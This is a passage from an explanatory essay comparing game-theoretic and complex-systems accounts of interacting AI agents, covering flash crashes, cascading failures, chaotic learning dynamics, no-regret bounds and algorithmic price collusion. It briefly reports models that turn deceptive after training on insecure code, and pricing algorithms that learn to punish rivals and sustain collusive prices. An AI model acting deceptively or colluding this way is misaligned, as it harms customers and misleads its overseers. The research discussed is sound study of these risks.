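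Jacob Leal and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,200 simulated minutes each and found an average of 8.8 flash crashes per run. They defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. When they removed the fast traders, no flash crashes occurred. The crashes happened when fast traders' orders had widened the gap between buying and selling prices and piled up on the selling side. When fast traders cancelled unfilled orders sooner, crashes became more frequent but shorter.

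The model shows that crashes can occur without bad news, without an unusually large seller and without any fast trader choosing its best response to the others. But it does not explain what happened on 6 May, when there was a very large seller and high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on three days without a crash. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models how crashes spread and is closer to the evidence. Its simulated traders come from earlier work by Paddrik and colleagues, who calibrated them to the behaviour that Kirilenko's team had recorded.

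The frequency of very brief crashes is still a reason to look for a general mechanism rather than an explanation based on one seller. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* cites a count of 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. Researchers continue to model how markets can produce such events by themselves. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), for example, examines what happens when traders borrow to invest and prices are only loosely tied to underlying value.

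### Cascades and shared flaws

In the flash crash, arbitrageurs spread the disruption from one market to another. Such links can let a single failure spread through a whole system. For example, ten agents stand in a ring, and each relies on information from its two neighbours. An agent stops working if at least half of its sources have stopped. If one agent stops, both its neighbours lose half their sources and stop too, and after five steps all ten have stopped.

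Now suppose each agent also relies on the agent two places away in each direction, so that it has four sources. If one agent fails, no other agent loses more than a quarter of its sources, and the failure spreads no further. But if two neighbours fail together, the agents on either side of the pair lose two of their four sources, and all ten agents have stopped after four steps. The two rings differ only in their links, since the agents follow the same rule in both.

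Game theorists can analyse the ring as a coordination game in which an agent wants to keep working only if more than half of its sources do. It is an equilibrium for every agent to work, and also for every agent to stop. Following the cascade step by step shows which of the two a particular fault leads to, information that the list of equilibria lacks.

Real cascades can pass between different kinds of network. Kolt and colleagues describe how power cuts can cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what complexity science and simulation have to offer* gives the example of the 2003 North American blackout. Overgrown trees caused short circuits in Ohio transmission lines, a bug in the alarm software made matters worse, and the failure spread across much of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario.

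The extra links in the second ring protect it against faults that occur one at a time, but agents built on the same model may all fail at once. Suppose each of ten agents fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, at least one agent fails on about 9.6% of days, and the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If a single shared flaw causes every failure, all ten fail together on 1% of days. Both cases average 0.1 failures a day, and someone who tested the agents one at a time could not tell whether their failures were independent or shared.

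Kolt and colleagues argue that AI is vulnerable to this second pattern because so many products use the same few foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many purposes). A minor defect in one of these models, or a weakness to a particular attack, can appear in every product built on it. Failures can also occur together across tasks. For instance, models that write insecure code tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings. Incentives probably add to the problem, because a developer who picks the most popular model benefits from its quality but does not bear the harm of making everyone's failures more alike.

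### Governing a system that may surprise

Kolt and colleagues also describe slower feedback loops. The output of today's models enters the training data of later ones, so errors and biases could compound. Developers also use AI models to evaluate the safety of other models. Kolt and colleagues expect such loops, together with cascades, to produce tail risks, or rare but very large harms. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects, since the worst cascades may be hard to foresee.

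They first recommend that regulators be able to intervene early and on a large scale, as governments must to contain an epidemic. This may require automated oversight, because people cannot check every system. They also want regulators to revise rules as information arrives, and to use open-ended standards rather than detailed lists of what is forbidden. Their most contentious recommendation is to act on less evidence when harm could spread quickly. If harm doubles every day, a ten-day delay makes it about 1,000 times larger, whereas ten days of unnecessary restrictions do only ten times as much harm as one day.

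That arithmetic holds only if the harm does multiply. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, since an isolated system is less dangerous. But they rely mainly on analogies with pandemics, power grids and finance, and they leave setting thresholds to future work. A regulator who acted on every failure that might spread could easily impose restrictions a thousand times to prevent one disaster.

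Mechanism design helps less here than in the pot game, where the organiser could calculate the right fine in advance. Game theory is still useful because, if companies know that the rules will change in response to their behaviour, they have a reason to behave differently while regulators are watching.

### Joining the fields

Some researchers think the two framings should be used together. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) compares how complex-systems science and multi-agent reinforcement learning study cooperation, and proposes combining the two fields. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in a shared environment and each adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Lewis Hammond, who led the 2025 taxonomy, is one of the paper's 14 authors.

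| | Complex-systems science | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
| Environment | Simple, with few variables | Detailed, with many variables |
| Cooperation | An action that agents can choose | A behaviour that agents must learn |
| Signs of success | A simple and plausible mechanism | High total welfare, and algorithms that scale up and cope with new situations |
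| Main tools | Equations for change over time | Algorithm design and simulation |

Barfuss and colleagues think complex-systems research and research on learning agents can each supply what the other lacks. Complex-systems models take little computation and can often be solved on paper, but the individuals in them are usually too simple. Learning agents are more sophisticated, but simulations of them take a lot of computation, involve randomness and are hard to interpret. Other agent-based models have a reputation for "garbage-in-garbage-out", because modellers can give the agents almost any rules. Letting agents learn their own behaviour removes some of that freedom.

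To connect the fields, they replace the random process of training with equations for its average course. In the version they illustrate, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with how much the result exceeded expectations, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and the first turns out one point better than expected while the second turns out as expected. At a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the first action rises from 50% to 52.5%. Repeating the calculation from many starting points produces a map of where the learners end up. In their example of a shared environment that can collapse, the outcome depends on both where the agents start and how heavily they weight future rewards.

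This approach overlaps with game theory. The equations describe agents playing a stochastic game, in which the players' actions change the situation they face next, and Barfuss and colleagues list evolutionary game theory among the tools of complex-systems research. They say economists have mostly used such models to study convergence to equilibrium, and physicists to study its absence.

The main weakness is that researchers usually apply the equations to very simple environments, often with only two agents. Barfuss and colleagues call it an open question when the same effects appear in large systems. The equations may also describe language-model agents poorly, since the agents on the two roads were not in training and reacted to text about their recent trips.

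Empirical game-theoretic analysis is an older hybrid of simulation and game theory. The analyst picks a few strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and looks for equilibria in the table of average payoffs. Barfuss and colleagues mention it as a way to reduce a complicated environment to a simple game, and cite a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Michael Wellman.

Suppose two companies can each give their purchasing agent a patient prompt or a pushy one. In simulations, each company earns 8 if both agents are patient and 5 if both are pushy. If only one agent is pushy, its company earns 10 and the other earns 3. The companies are then in a Prisoners' Dilemma, which neither could have found by reading the prompts. The payoffs already include the effects of any feedback loops or cascades during the simulations.

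The work required grows quickly with the number of agents and strategies. Ten interchangeable agents with two strategies produce only 11 combinations, but 50 agents with five strategies produce 316,251. The results also apply only to the strategies the analyst included. An equilibrium between patient and pushy prompts may disappear once somebody writes a third kind.

Even a complete payoff table does not show how agents would move between strategies. Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2019 with alpha-rank, which ranks strategies by their long-run success in an imagined process of copying. In its simplest form, everyone in a population uses one strategy until a newcomer tries another. If the newcomer does better, the others usually copy it until the whole population has switched. A strategy's score is the share of time the population spends using it.

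Alpha-rank can give a very different answer from equilibrium analysis. Suppose strategy A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1, and the loser always loses as much as the winner gains. In the only Nash equilibrium, players choose C ten times out of twelve, and A and B once each. Under alpha-rank, if better strategies almost always spread, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B in an endless cycle, with each in use a third of the time. The better forecast depends on how players change their strategies. Companies that copy last month's winning agent will behave more like the cycle, while companies that calculate the best mixture will be closer to the equilibrium.

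### Can anything be called complex?

The Effective Altruism Forum post that described the 2003 blackout recommended complexity science, but a reader with a background in theoretical physics objected that the field has no real subject. The reader argued that the only meaningful definition of a complex system is a system that nobody can yet analyse mathematically, and that a science of such systems makes as little sense as a science of all animals except jellyfish, snails, lemurs and stingrays. The reader added that the field's precise ideas, such as phase transitions, come from physics and mathematics, while others, such as emergence, are too vague to use. The post's author replied that the label encourages researchers to work across disciplines, but conceded that most complexity scientists rarely use "complexity" or "emergence" in their published papers. Arthur himself calls complexity a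 movement within the sciences, not a theory.

The objection is right that calling a system "complex" does not explain what it does. Markets were as complex on 5 May 2010 as on 6 May, so their complexity cannot explain why they crashed on 6 May and not the day before. But the objection does not apply to more specific claims, whose truth does not depend on the word. The results could have contradicted those claims. Jacob Leal and colleagues could have found as many crashes without fast traders as with them, and Arthur's simulated market could have settled at Lucas's price, as Sargent expected.

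Kolt and colleagues are more open to criticism. Their claim that AI systems have feedback loops, cascades and emergent properties rules out very little, since the same is true of most large organisations. Their argument for acting early is more specific, but it depends on harm multiplying, and it would apply equally well to a system that nobody called complex.

Equilibrium explanations can be adjusted just as easily to fit contrary evidence. Farmer and Geanakoplos point out that no trader should be able to keep beating an efficient market through skill, but if one does, a defender of market efficiency can always say that the trader was being paid for taking a risk nobody had observed.

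## What learning dynamics show that an equilibrium does not

Either framing can be made to fit an event after it happens, but they differ on whether adapting agents reach an equilibrium. Researchers can check this in advance, by proof or simulation, if they specify the game and the rule by which the agents adapt. Agents reach an equilibrium in some kinds of game, but in others they circle it, overshoot it or move unpredictably. This limits a common informal defence of the Nash equilibrium, which *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes as the claim that "the players will eventually get there".

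### Rock-paper-scissors

The only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose that two players start somewhere else and learn from experience, using successful moves more often and unsuccessful ones less. The replicator equation is a standard model of this kind of learning:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

Here xᵢ is the probability that the first player chooses move i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that probability changes over time t. A is the table of the first player's payoffs, with a row for each of its own moves and a column for each of its opponent's. y lists the opponent's probabilities, so (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against this opponent. The last term, x·Ay, is the average payoff of the first player's current mixture of moves. A move with a higher average payoff than the mixture therefore becomes more likely, at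 a rate proportional to its current probability. The second player follows the same equation with its own payoffs.

Software agents usually learn in rounds, and the matching rule for rounds is multiplicative weights:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) × e^(ηuᵢ(t)) / Z(t)

In this version, uᵢ(t) is the payoff to move i in round t, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and Z(t) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The learning rate η (eta) sets how strongly the player reacts to each round.

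Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let both players start with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Paper then earns 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so both players gradually play paper more often. Once paper is common enough, scissors earns the most, and later rock does.

The players never reach the equilibrium. Every move beats one move and loses to one, so the payoffs of the three moves always sum to zero, and two identical players also average zero against each other. The growth rates of the three probabilities therefore sum to zero, which keeps the product of the probabilities constant. That product starts at 1/32, but it would have to be 1/27 at the equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights, the product instead shrinks a little every round, so the players spiral slowly away from the equilibrium.

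Learning that moves in a regular circle is at least predictable, but a small change to the payoffs can remove that regularity. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) changed rock-paper-scissors so that one player paid the other a small amount after each tie. The game remained zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain was always the other's loss, and its equilibrium did not change. With a payment of 0.25, learning was chaotic when the first player started out choosing paper 1%, 2% or 3% of the time, but regular when it started at 4% or 5%. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially until the two paths no longer resemble each other. In the most chaotic of these runs, the difference grew tenfold about every 47 units of time. They found no chaos without the payment.

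Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either converge to the equilibrium or become chaotic. Regular cycles should not survive between clever players, because a player who spots a cycle can exploit it, but an opponent cannot forecast either equilibrium play or chaos. If they are right, greater capability would remove the cycles without guaranteeing an equilibrium.

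Human players do not settle either. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups of players repeatedly paired at random. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* describes a sharper test, in which groups of 12 people played 100 rounds and the experimenters varied the reward for winning relative to tying. At equilibrium, each move is played a third of the time whatever the reward, so equilibrium analysis predicts no difference between groups. Evolutionary models correctly predicted that groups would stray further from an even mixture when the reward for winning was only slightly larger than the reward for tying.

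### The two roads with a learning rate

Chaos is more worrying in the two-road traffic experiment than between direct opponents, because all the drivers want to avoid crowding, whereas one opponent's loss is the other's gain. Game theorists call the traffic experiment a potential game, meaning that a single quantity falls whenever a driver moves to a faster road. The lowest point of that quantity is an equilibrium. Drivers who adjust in small enough steps will reach it, but those who take large steps can overshoot it.

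Suppose a large population of drivers follows multiplicative weights, and 70% of them start on one road. Their trips take 76 minutes, and trips on the other road take 44. If the learning rate η is 0.02 per minute of difference, the share on the first road falls to 55% the next day and 51% the day after, and soon settles at 50%. If η is 0.1, the share falls to 9%, jumps to 99%, and ends up swinging indefinitely between about 98% and 2%. The change from settling to swinging occurs at η = 0.05, even though the incentives, information and equilibrium are the same above and below that value.

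In the swinging case, each road carries half the traffic on average and has an average travel time of 60 minutes, as in equilibrium. But the average trip takes 97 minutes, because nearly everyone is on the crowded road on any day. The language-model agents that received no broadcast swung in much the same way, with a typical trip of 96 minutes. The match is partly luck, since nobody fitted the 0.1 to their behaviour.

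*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof allows any number of types of driver, each with its own starting habits and learning rate, and makes each road's cost proportional to its traffic. The population converges to an equilibrium if everyone learns slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if the roads differ and everyone learns fast enough. Whatever the learning rates, each road's average traffic and average cost match the equilibrium, but the total cost to drivers is higher outside equilibrium. Total cost does not simply rise with disorder, since some chaotic runs in the paper's simulations cost less than regular cycles. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) found chaos in similarly simple games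 when agents copy more successful ones and revise their choices in large steps.

The remedy here is to make the agents adjust less each day, without changing their incentives. Hammond and colleagues mention similar remedies for the most important systems. Regulators might limit the size and frequency of learning updates, stagger the updates of different models or return agents to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold.

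### Where learning does settle

In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied every kind of game with two players and two options, using a flexible learning model that economists have fitted to human behaviour with some success. Players who forget quickly or barely respond to payoffs end up choosing almost at random, which may be far from any equilibrium. When players respond strongly, play settles if their best replies lead to a combination that suits both. If each player's best reply gives the other a reason to switch, as when one wants to match and the other wants to differ, play often cycles and is sometimes chaotic.

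The table combines these results with those of other researchers.

| Kind of game | Example | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| One option is always better | Prisoners' Dilemma | Settle at or near the equilibrium |
| Players gain by matching | Choosing a shared technical standard | Settle on one of several equilibria, depending on where they start |
| Potential game | Two roads | Settle if they adjust in small steps, but may cycle or become chaotic in large ones |
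| Two-player zero-sum game | Rock-paper-scissors | Circle the equilibrium under the replicator equation, or reach it with certain purpose-built algorithms |

The purpose-built algorithms in the last row include optimistic mirror descent, in which each player adjusts as though its opponent's latest behaviour will continue. This damps the circling. Developers can use such an algorithm when they control both players in training, but they cannot make someone else's agent use it.

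Textbooks often say that ordinary learners also converge in zero-sum games, meaning that their average play approaches the equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* objects to calling this convergence, because the learners' actual play can keep circling the equilibrium, as the moon circles the earth.

### More players

These examples are small, and researchers chose several of them for their problematic dynamics. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studies typical games instead, by drawing the payoffs at random. Each player scores every action based on what it would have earned in earlier rounds, and chooses high-scoring actions more often.

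Three quantities largely determine what happens: the number of players, p; how far their interests conflict, from identical payoffs to payoffs that always add up to zero; and the ratio α/β. Here α is the rate at which players forget old results, and β is how sharply they favour high scores, so a high ratio means that players have short memories and favour high scores only weakly.

When interests conflict, players with a high enough ratio α/β settle on a single stable point, and those with a low ratio usually behave chaotically. The threshold rises with the number of players, p. Sanders and colleagues calculate that when players' payoffs are unrelated, play settles only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), which is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. As the number of players grows without limit, the parameter region where competitive play settles disappears.

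When players' interests are aligned, having more players leads to a different problem. Learners still converge, but they can converge to many different points, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

In the chaotic runs, calm periods alternate with turbulent ones, as in financial markets. A player's probability of taking a particular action can vary by a factor of up to 10²⁰ over time, so a safety evaluator could watch for a long time without seeing an action that later becomes common.

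How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether their interactions resemble random games with very many actions. The formula assumes an unlimited number of actions, and it fit less closely in the largest simulations, where five players had only four actions each. Real interactions also often have structure. Traffic, for example, has the potential that leads slow learners towards equilibrium, which random games almost never have. Sanders and colleagues also studied only one family of learning rules.

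### Could a better learning rule always reach equilibrium?

Milionis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no learning rule can succeed in every game. These learners may fail because their rules are crude, but under those conditions a more refined rule would also fail in some games.

The result covers any fixed rule that determines the players' next probabilities from their current ones, with no sudden jumps, no randomness and no memory of earlier rounds. The rule succeeds if players approach the set of equilibria from every starting point and stay put once they are at any equilibrium. The proof uses a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six straight edges in the four-dimensional space of possible strategies. No such rule can draw the whole space onto the loop while holding the loop still, because the loop surrounds a hole and the space has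 none. A rubber disc likewise can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Some starting points must therefore lead to a cycle, to a resting place that is not an equilibrium, or away from an equilibrium.

This game is degenerate, meaning that exact coincidences among its payoffs give it infinitely many equilibria. Such games are rare, since a tiny random change to the payoffs would remove the coincidences. Milionis and colleagues anticipated the objection that their result depends on a rare case, and extended it to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, that amount can be as large as about 0.09, and the failure then also occurs in a range of games with similar payoffs. However, they point to earlier work in which players who experiment at random almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium.

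Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* how much the proof depends on its conditions. In any non-degenerate game, players can always reach an equilibrium by a simple rule of picking one and moving straight towards it. But this rule can't be a model of learning, because the players would have to know the equilibrium before they start.

Finding an equilibrium is hard even with two players. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same difficulty blocks every practical learning rule. Under their conjecture, if a rule reached equilibrium in every game with a reasonable amount of computation per step, every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture is strong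 because it covers even rules that take an astronomically large number of steps.

They prove the conjecture only for the walk-straight rule. For rules with an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium, they prove a similar result under a stronger assumption about which problems are hard. They also show that the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle the general case, since a rule could converge while revealing almost nothing about the equilibrium it was approaching.

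These results all concern the worst case, and an analyst of a particular market or road network does not need a learning rule that works in every possible game. But the results do show that an analyst cannot assume equilibrium just because the agents learn. Anyone who uses an equilibrium as a forecast has to give a reason why these particular agents would reach it in this particular game.

Biggar and colleagues suggest that the long-run behaviour of the replicator equation from each possible starting point should replace the Nash equilibrium as the standard account of what a game leads to. That behaviour may be a resting point, a cycle or something more complicated. They conjecture that a computer could list these possibilities efficiently for any game. An earlier result suggests that the list may sometimes be of little use. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix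 Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, with suitable payoffs, the replicator equation can approximate almost any smooth dynamical system arbitrarily closely, including the chaotic Lorenz system. They conclude that a general understanding of learning in games is almost certainly out of reach.

### A shared resource that can collapse

Even when learning always leads to an equilibrium, the path it takes can matter. Barfuss and colleagues give an example of a collapsing environment with two agents and two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, each agent earns more by defecting, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at the next step. In the degraded state, each agent loses 5 at every step, and the chance of recovery is 1% per step, so a collapse lasts about 100 steps on average.

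The outcome depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agents care about the future. At a discount factor of 0.7, a reward counts for 70% of its value if it is one step away, 49% if it is two steps away, and so on. The total discounted loss from a collapse until recovery is about 16 at a discount factor of 0.7 and about 32 at 0.85, so agents with the higher factor have much more reason to avoid a collapse.

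Barfuss and colleagues ran the learning equations from 250 random starting points for each discount factor. With discount factors below about 0.7, the agents always ended up defecting, and above about 0.85 they always ended up cooperating. In between, both outcomes were stable. An abrupt change in a system's behaviour caused by a small shift in a parameter is called a critical transition.

A game theorist could find the thresholds without simulating any learning. Barfuss and colleagues point out that one can calculate how much agents must care about the future for cooperation to prevail. The calculation would also show two stable outcomes between the thresholds. The learning equations add three things.

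Learning dynamics show how likely each outcome is. The basin of attraction of cooperation is the set of starting points from which the agents end up cooperating. As the discount factor rises, this basin grows steadily until it includes every starting point. Near the basin's edge, a tiny difference in how cooperative one agent is at the start determines whether both end up cooperating.

Learning dynamics also show how long learning takes. At a discount factor of about 0.75, it takes roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. Two runs that started almost on the edge of the basin seemed to have converged after about 180 steps. They stayed nearly still for more than 200 steps, then moved to opposite outcomes. An evaluator who stopped the test at step 300 would have recorded the same stable behaviour in both. The slowdown can also be a warning, since a system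 that takes unusually long to settle may be close to a threshold.

Finally, the outcome can depend on the past, an effect physicists call hysteresis. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, defecting agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. The agents then kept cooperating until the researchers lowered it to about 0.7. Between these values, an observer can't predict what the agents will do from the current discount factor alone.

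Developers choose the discount factor in reinforcement learning. A developer whose agents are stuck defecting at 0.75 could raise it above 0.83 for a while and then return it to 0.75, and the agents should continue to cooperate. But a developer who lowered it from 0.85 to 0.71 would seem to have done no harm, and then a further small cut would end cooperation, which undoing that cut would not restore.

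Barfuss and colleagues expect the same effects in larger systems but leave it open when they occur.

### What game theorists can guarantee without convergence

Game theorists have known since Lloyd Shapley's work in 1964 that learning can fail to converge. But they rightly point out that a designer may only need the agents to do reasonably well on average, not to reach an equilibrium.

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using its best single action in every round, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Under no-regret learning, average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights has this property if the learning rate falls towards zero at a suitable pace.

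If every agent learns in this way, no agent could have gained noticeably, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. Game theorists call a probability distribution over the agents' joint actions a coarse correlated equilibrium if it has this property. The distribution obtained by picking a past round at random therefore approaches the set of such equilibria, even if the agents' daily behaviour never settles. In a potential game like the two roads, this result is nearly as good as convergence. A driver who averaged the travel times of the two roads would get 60.8 minutes, so 50 no-regret drivers must in the long run average no more than that. This requires them to stay within about four drivers of an even split on a typical day.

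Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that many bounds on the price of anarchy carry over to such agents automatically. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the best outcome. Each agent would have some cost if it alone switched from s to its part in s*. The game is smooth if, for every s, these costs add up to at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where λ and μ are fixed numbers and μ is below 1.

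In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the sum. Therefore C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and rearranging gives C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] × C(s*). The same steps work for agents with no regret if we replace C(s) with average cost over time, because on average these agents would not have gained by switching either. The limit therefore holds even if the agents never settle into an equilibrium.

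In congestion games where delays rise linearly with traffic, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so the total delay is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. This limit holds for every such game, so it can be loose in a particular one. In the two-road example, it would allow an average of 150 minutes, although no trip can take more than 100. The no-regret condition alone gives a much tighter limit of 60.8 minutes.

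This reply answers much of the case against equilibrium analysis. It applies to cycles and chaos without requiring a designer to predict either, and the designer can check the condition by measuring each agent's regret. In two-player zero-sum games, chaotic replicator learners do as well on average as they would in equilibrium.

But the drivers who swung between the roads with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 did not meet the condition. They averaged 97 minutes, when staying on either road would have averaged 60, so their regret was 37 minutes a day and never shrank. Bielawski and colleagues make the same point about fast learners in general. A developer can lower the learning rate over time, but an agent that has almost stopped adjusting will be slow to respond when somebody replaces the agents around it.

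### What an average leaves out

No regret is also a modest standard, because it compares the agent's results only with those of repeating one fixed action. Suppose two players both choose rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat this forever. Every round is a tie, and no fixed action would have done better, so neither player has any regret, even though a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

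The comparison also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. This makes sense when one driver among thousands changes roads, but not when an agent's action changes what happens next. In the collapsing environment, an agent that measured its regret round by round would compare its action with another in the same degraded state, leaving out the collapse that the other action might have prevented. Researchers can define regret over whole policies to include such effects, but the ordinary guarantees do not cover this kind of regret.

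For someone concerned with disasters, the main gap is that low average regret can hide a very bad episode. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights allows a total regret of about √(0.35T) over T rounds. If agents act once a second, a trading day of six and a half hours has 23,400 rounds, so the guarantee allows a total regret of about 90. An agent could receive a payoff of 0 for 90 seconds in a row, when the other action would have paid 1 each time, and still meet the guarantee. By Hammond and colleagues' account, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes during the flash crash of 2010.

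The payoffs should reflect how bad a crash is, but the amount of regret the guarantee allows grows with the range of the payoffs. If the worst outcome is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary loss, the guarantee also allows 1,000 times as much regret.

Payoffs can be acceptable on average but not in individual rounds. Sato and colleagues found that their chaotic players earned the equilibrium payoff on average but strayed further from it in single rounds, so a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium. An average also doesn't show when losses will come or whether they will happen together, which someone needs to know when deciding how much spare capacity to keep or when to pause a market.

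### Evidence from language models

Most of these results are about simple learning rules, but many AI agents now in use are language models that do not learn between rounds in this way. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. One of the few examples they could cite with large models was a loop in which one model described images and another drew them. The loop could be stable or unstable depending on the first input.

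Later work has found extreme sensitivity in language models, though of a different kind. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of models that discuss a question and decide jointly. Tiny changes that should have made no difference sometimes led to different decisions, even when the researchers removed all deliberate randomness. The researchers could induce and partly control this instability, but they do not claim to have proved that the committees are chaotic or that all committees are unstable.

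Part of the explanation may lie inside each model. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) traces unpredictable output to the rounding of numbers during computation. Small changes had no effect for some inputs, while for others the output was extremely sensitive to them. For the rest, real differences in the input outweighed the rounding errors. A model writes one word at a time, so a rounding error that changes a close choice between two words can alter everything it writes afterwards, and other agents then respond to the altered text. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) examines this step directly by keeping a committee's structure fixed and testing whether a small change inside a model leads to a different transcript.

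These committees are not learning to play a game, so they are not examples of the chaos that Sato or Sanders and their colleagues describe. The agents on the two roads are closer examples because they responded to the results of earlier rounds, but neither their swings nor their lock-in was chaotic. For now, chaotic learning among frontier models is a prediction from simpler systems.

Researchers have measured enough sensitivity to affect how developers should test groups of agents. A committee of agents can give a sensible answer in one run and the opposite answer after a trivial change to the input, so one successful run is weak evidence of how it will behave.

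## Pricing and bidding algorithms studied under both framings

Markets allow a closer comparison of the two framings, because economists have used both to explain the same behaviour and can check the explanations against experiments and field data. When competing pricing programs keep prices high, a game theorist looks for a strategy that makes price cuts unprofitable, such as a threat to retaliate. A researcher who studies learning dynamics looks at how each program's estimates change as the others adapt, and may find no threat. Some accounts mix the two framings. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes silent collusion between electricity companies both as a feedback structure and as convergence on "cooperative equilibria".

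A high price alone does not support either the complex-systems or the game-theoretic explanation. Hammond and colleagues describe how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. This was a runaway feedback loop, and neither seller could profit because nobody would pay that price.

### Why rivals might keep prices high

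*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. Customers can buy either product or neither. If the sellers compete only once, their equilibrium price is about 1.47. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, which would raise each seller's profit from 0.22 to 0.34 per potential customer. But a seller whose rival charged 1.93 could earn 0.41 by dropping its price to 1.66, so the high price is not an equilibrium of the one-off game.

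Sellers can sustain a higher price when they compete repeatedly. Suppose each seller charges 1.93 until the other undercuts it, and 1.47 forever after. A seller that undercuts then gains 0.07 in profit once and loses 0.11 in every later round. Undercutting is unprofitable overall if sellers value the next round's profit at more than about 40% of this round's. By the folk theorem, patient sellers could sustain many other prices too.

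Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments, since sellers might also charge too much because they have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Each seller's program chose among 15 prices based on both sellers' prices in the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, it updated the entry for the price it had just charged. It chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less. The programs had no information about demand, could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

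The study covered 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. Average profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Sellers temporarily punished a price cut, then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

Further checks support the game-theoretic reading. The programs in the main experiments valued the next round's profit at 95% of this round's. When Calvano and colleagues lowered this to 35%, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, the gain was only slightly larger than the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. In the setting they examined most closely, about half the sessions ended in an exact Nash equilibrium,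 and sellers lost only 0.2% of their profits on average by not responding perfectly.

When the programs gave even less weight to the future, profits rose slightly again, although the theory implies that they should have kept falling. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the change also affected how fast the programs learned, which is an explanation based on learning dynamics.

### High prices without punishment

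Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied simpler learners that cannot punish rivals because they don't remember what those rivals did. The learners play a two-player version of the earlier pot game. Each can keep $2 or invest it in a shared pot, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2. Investing represents charging a high price. At g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80.

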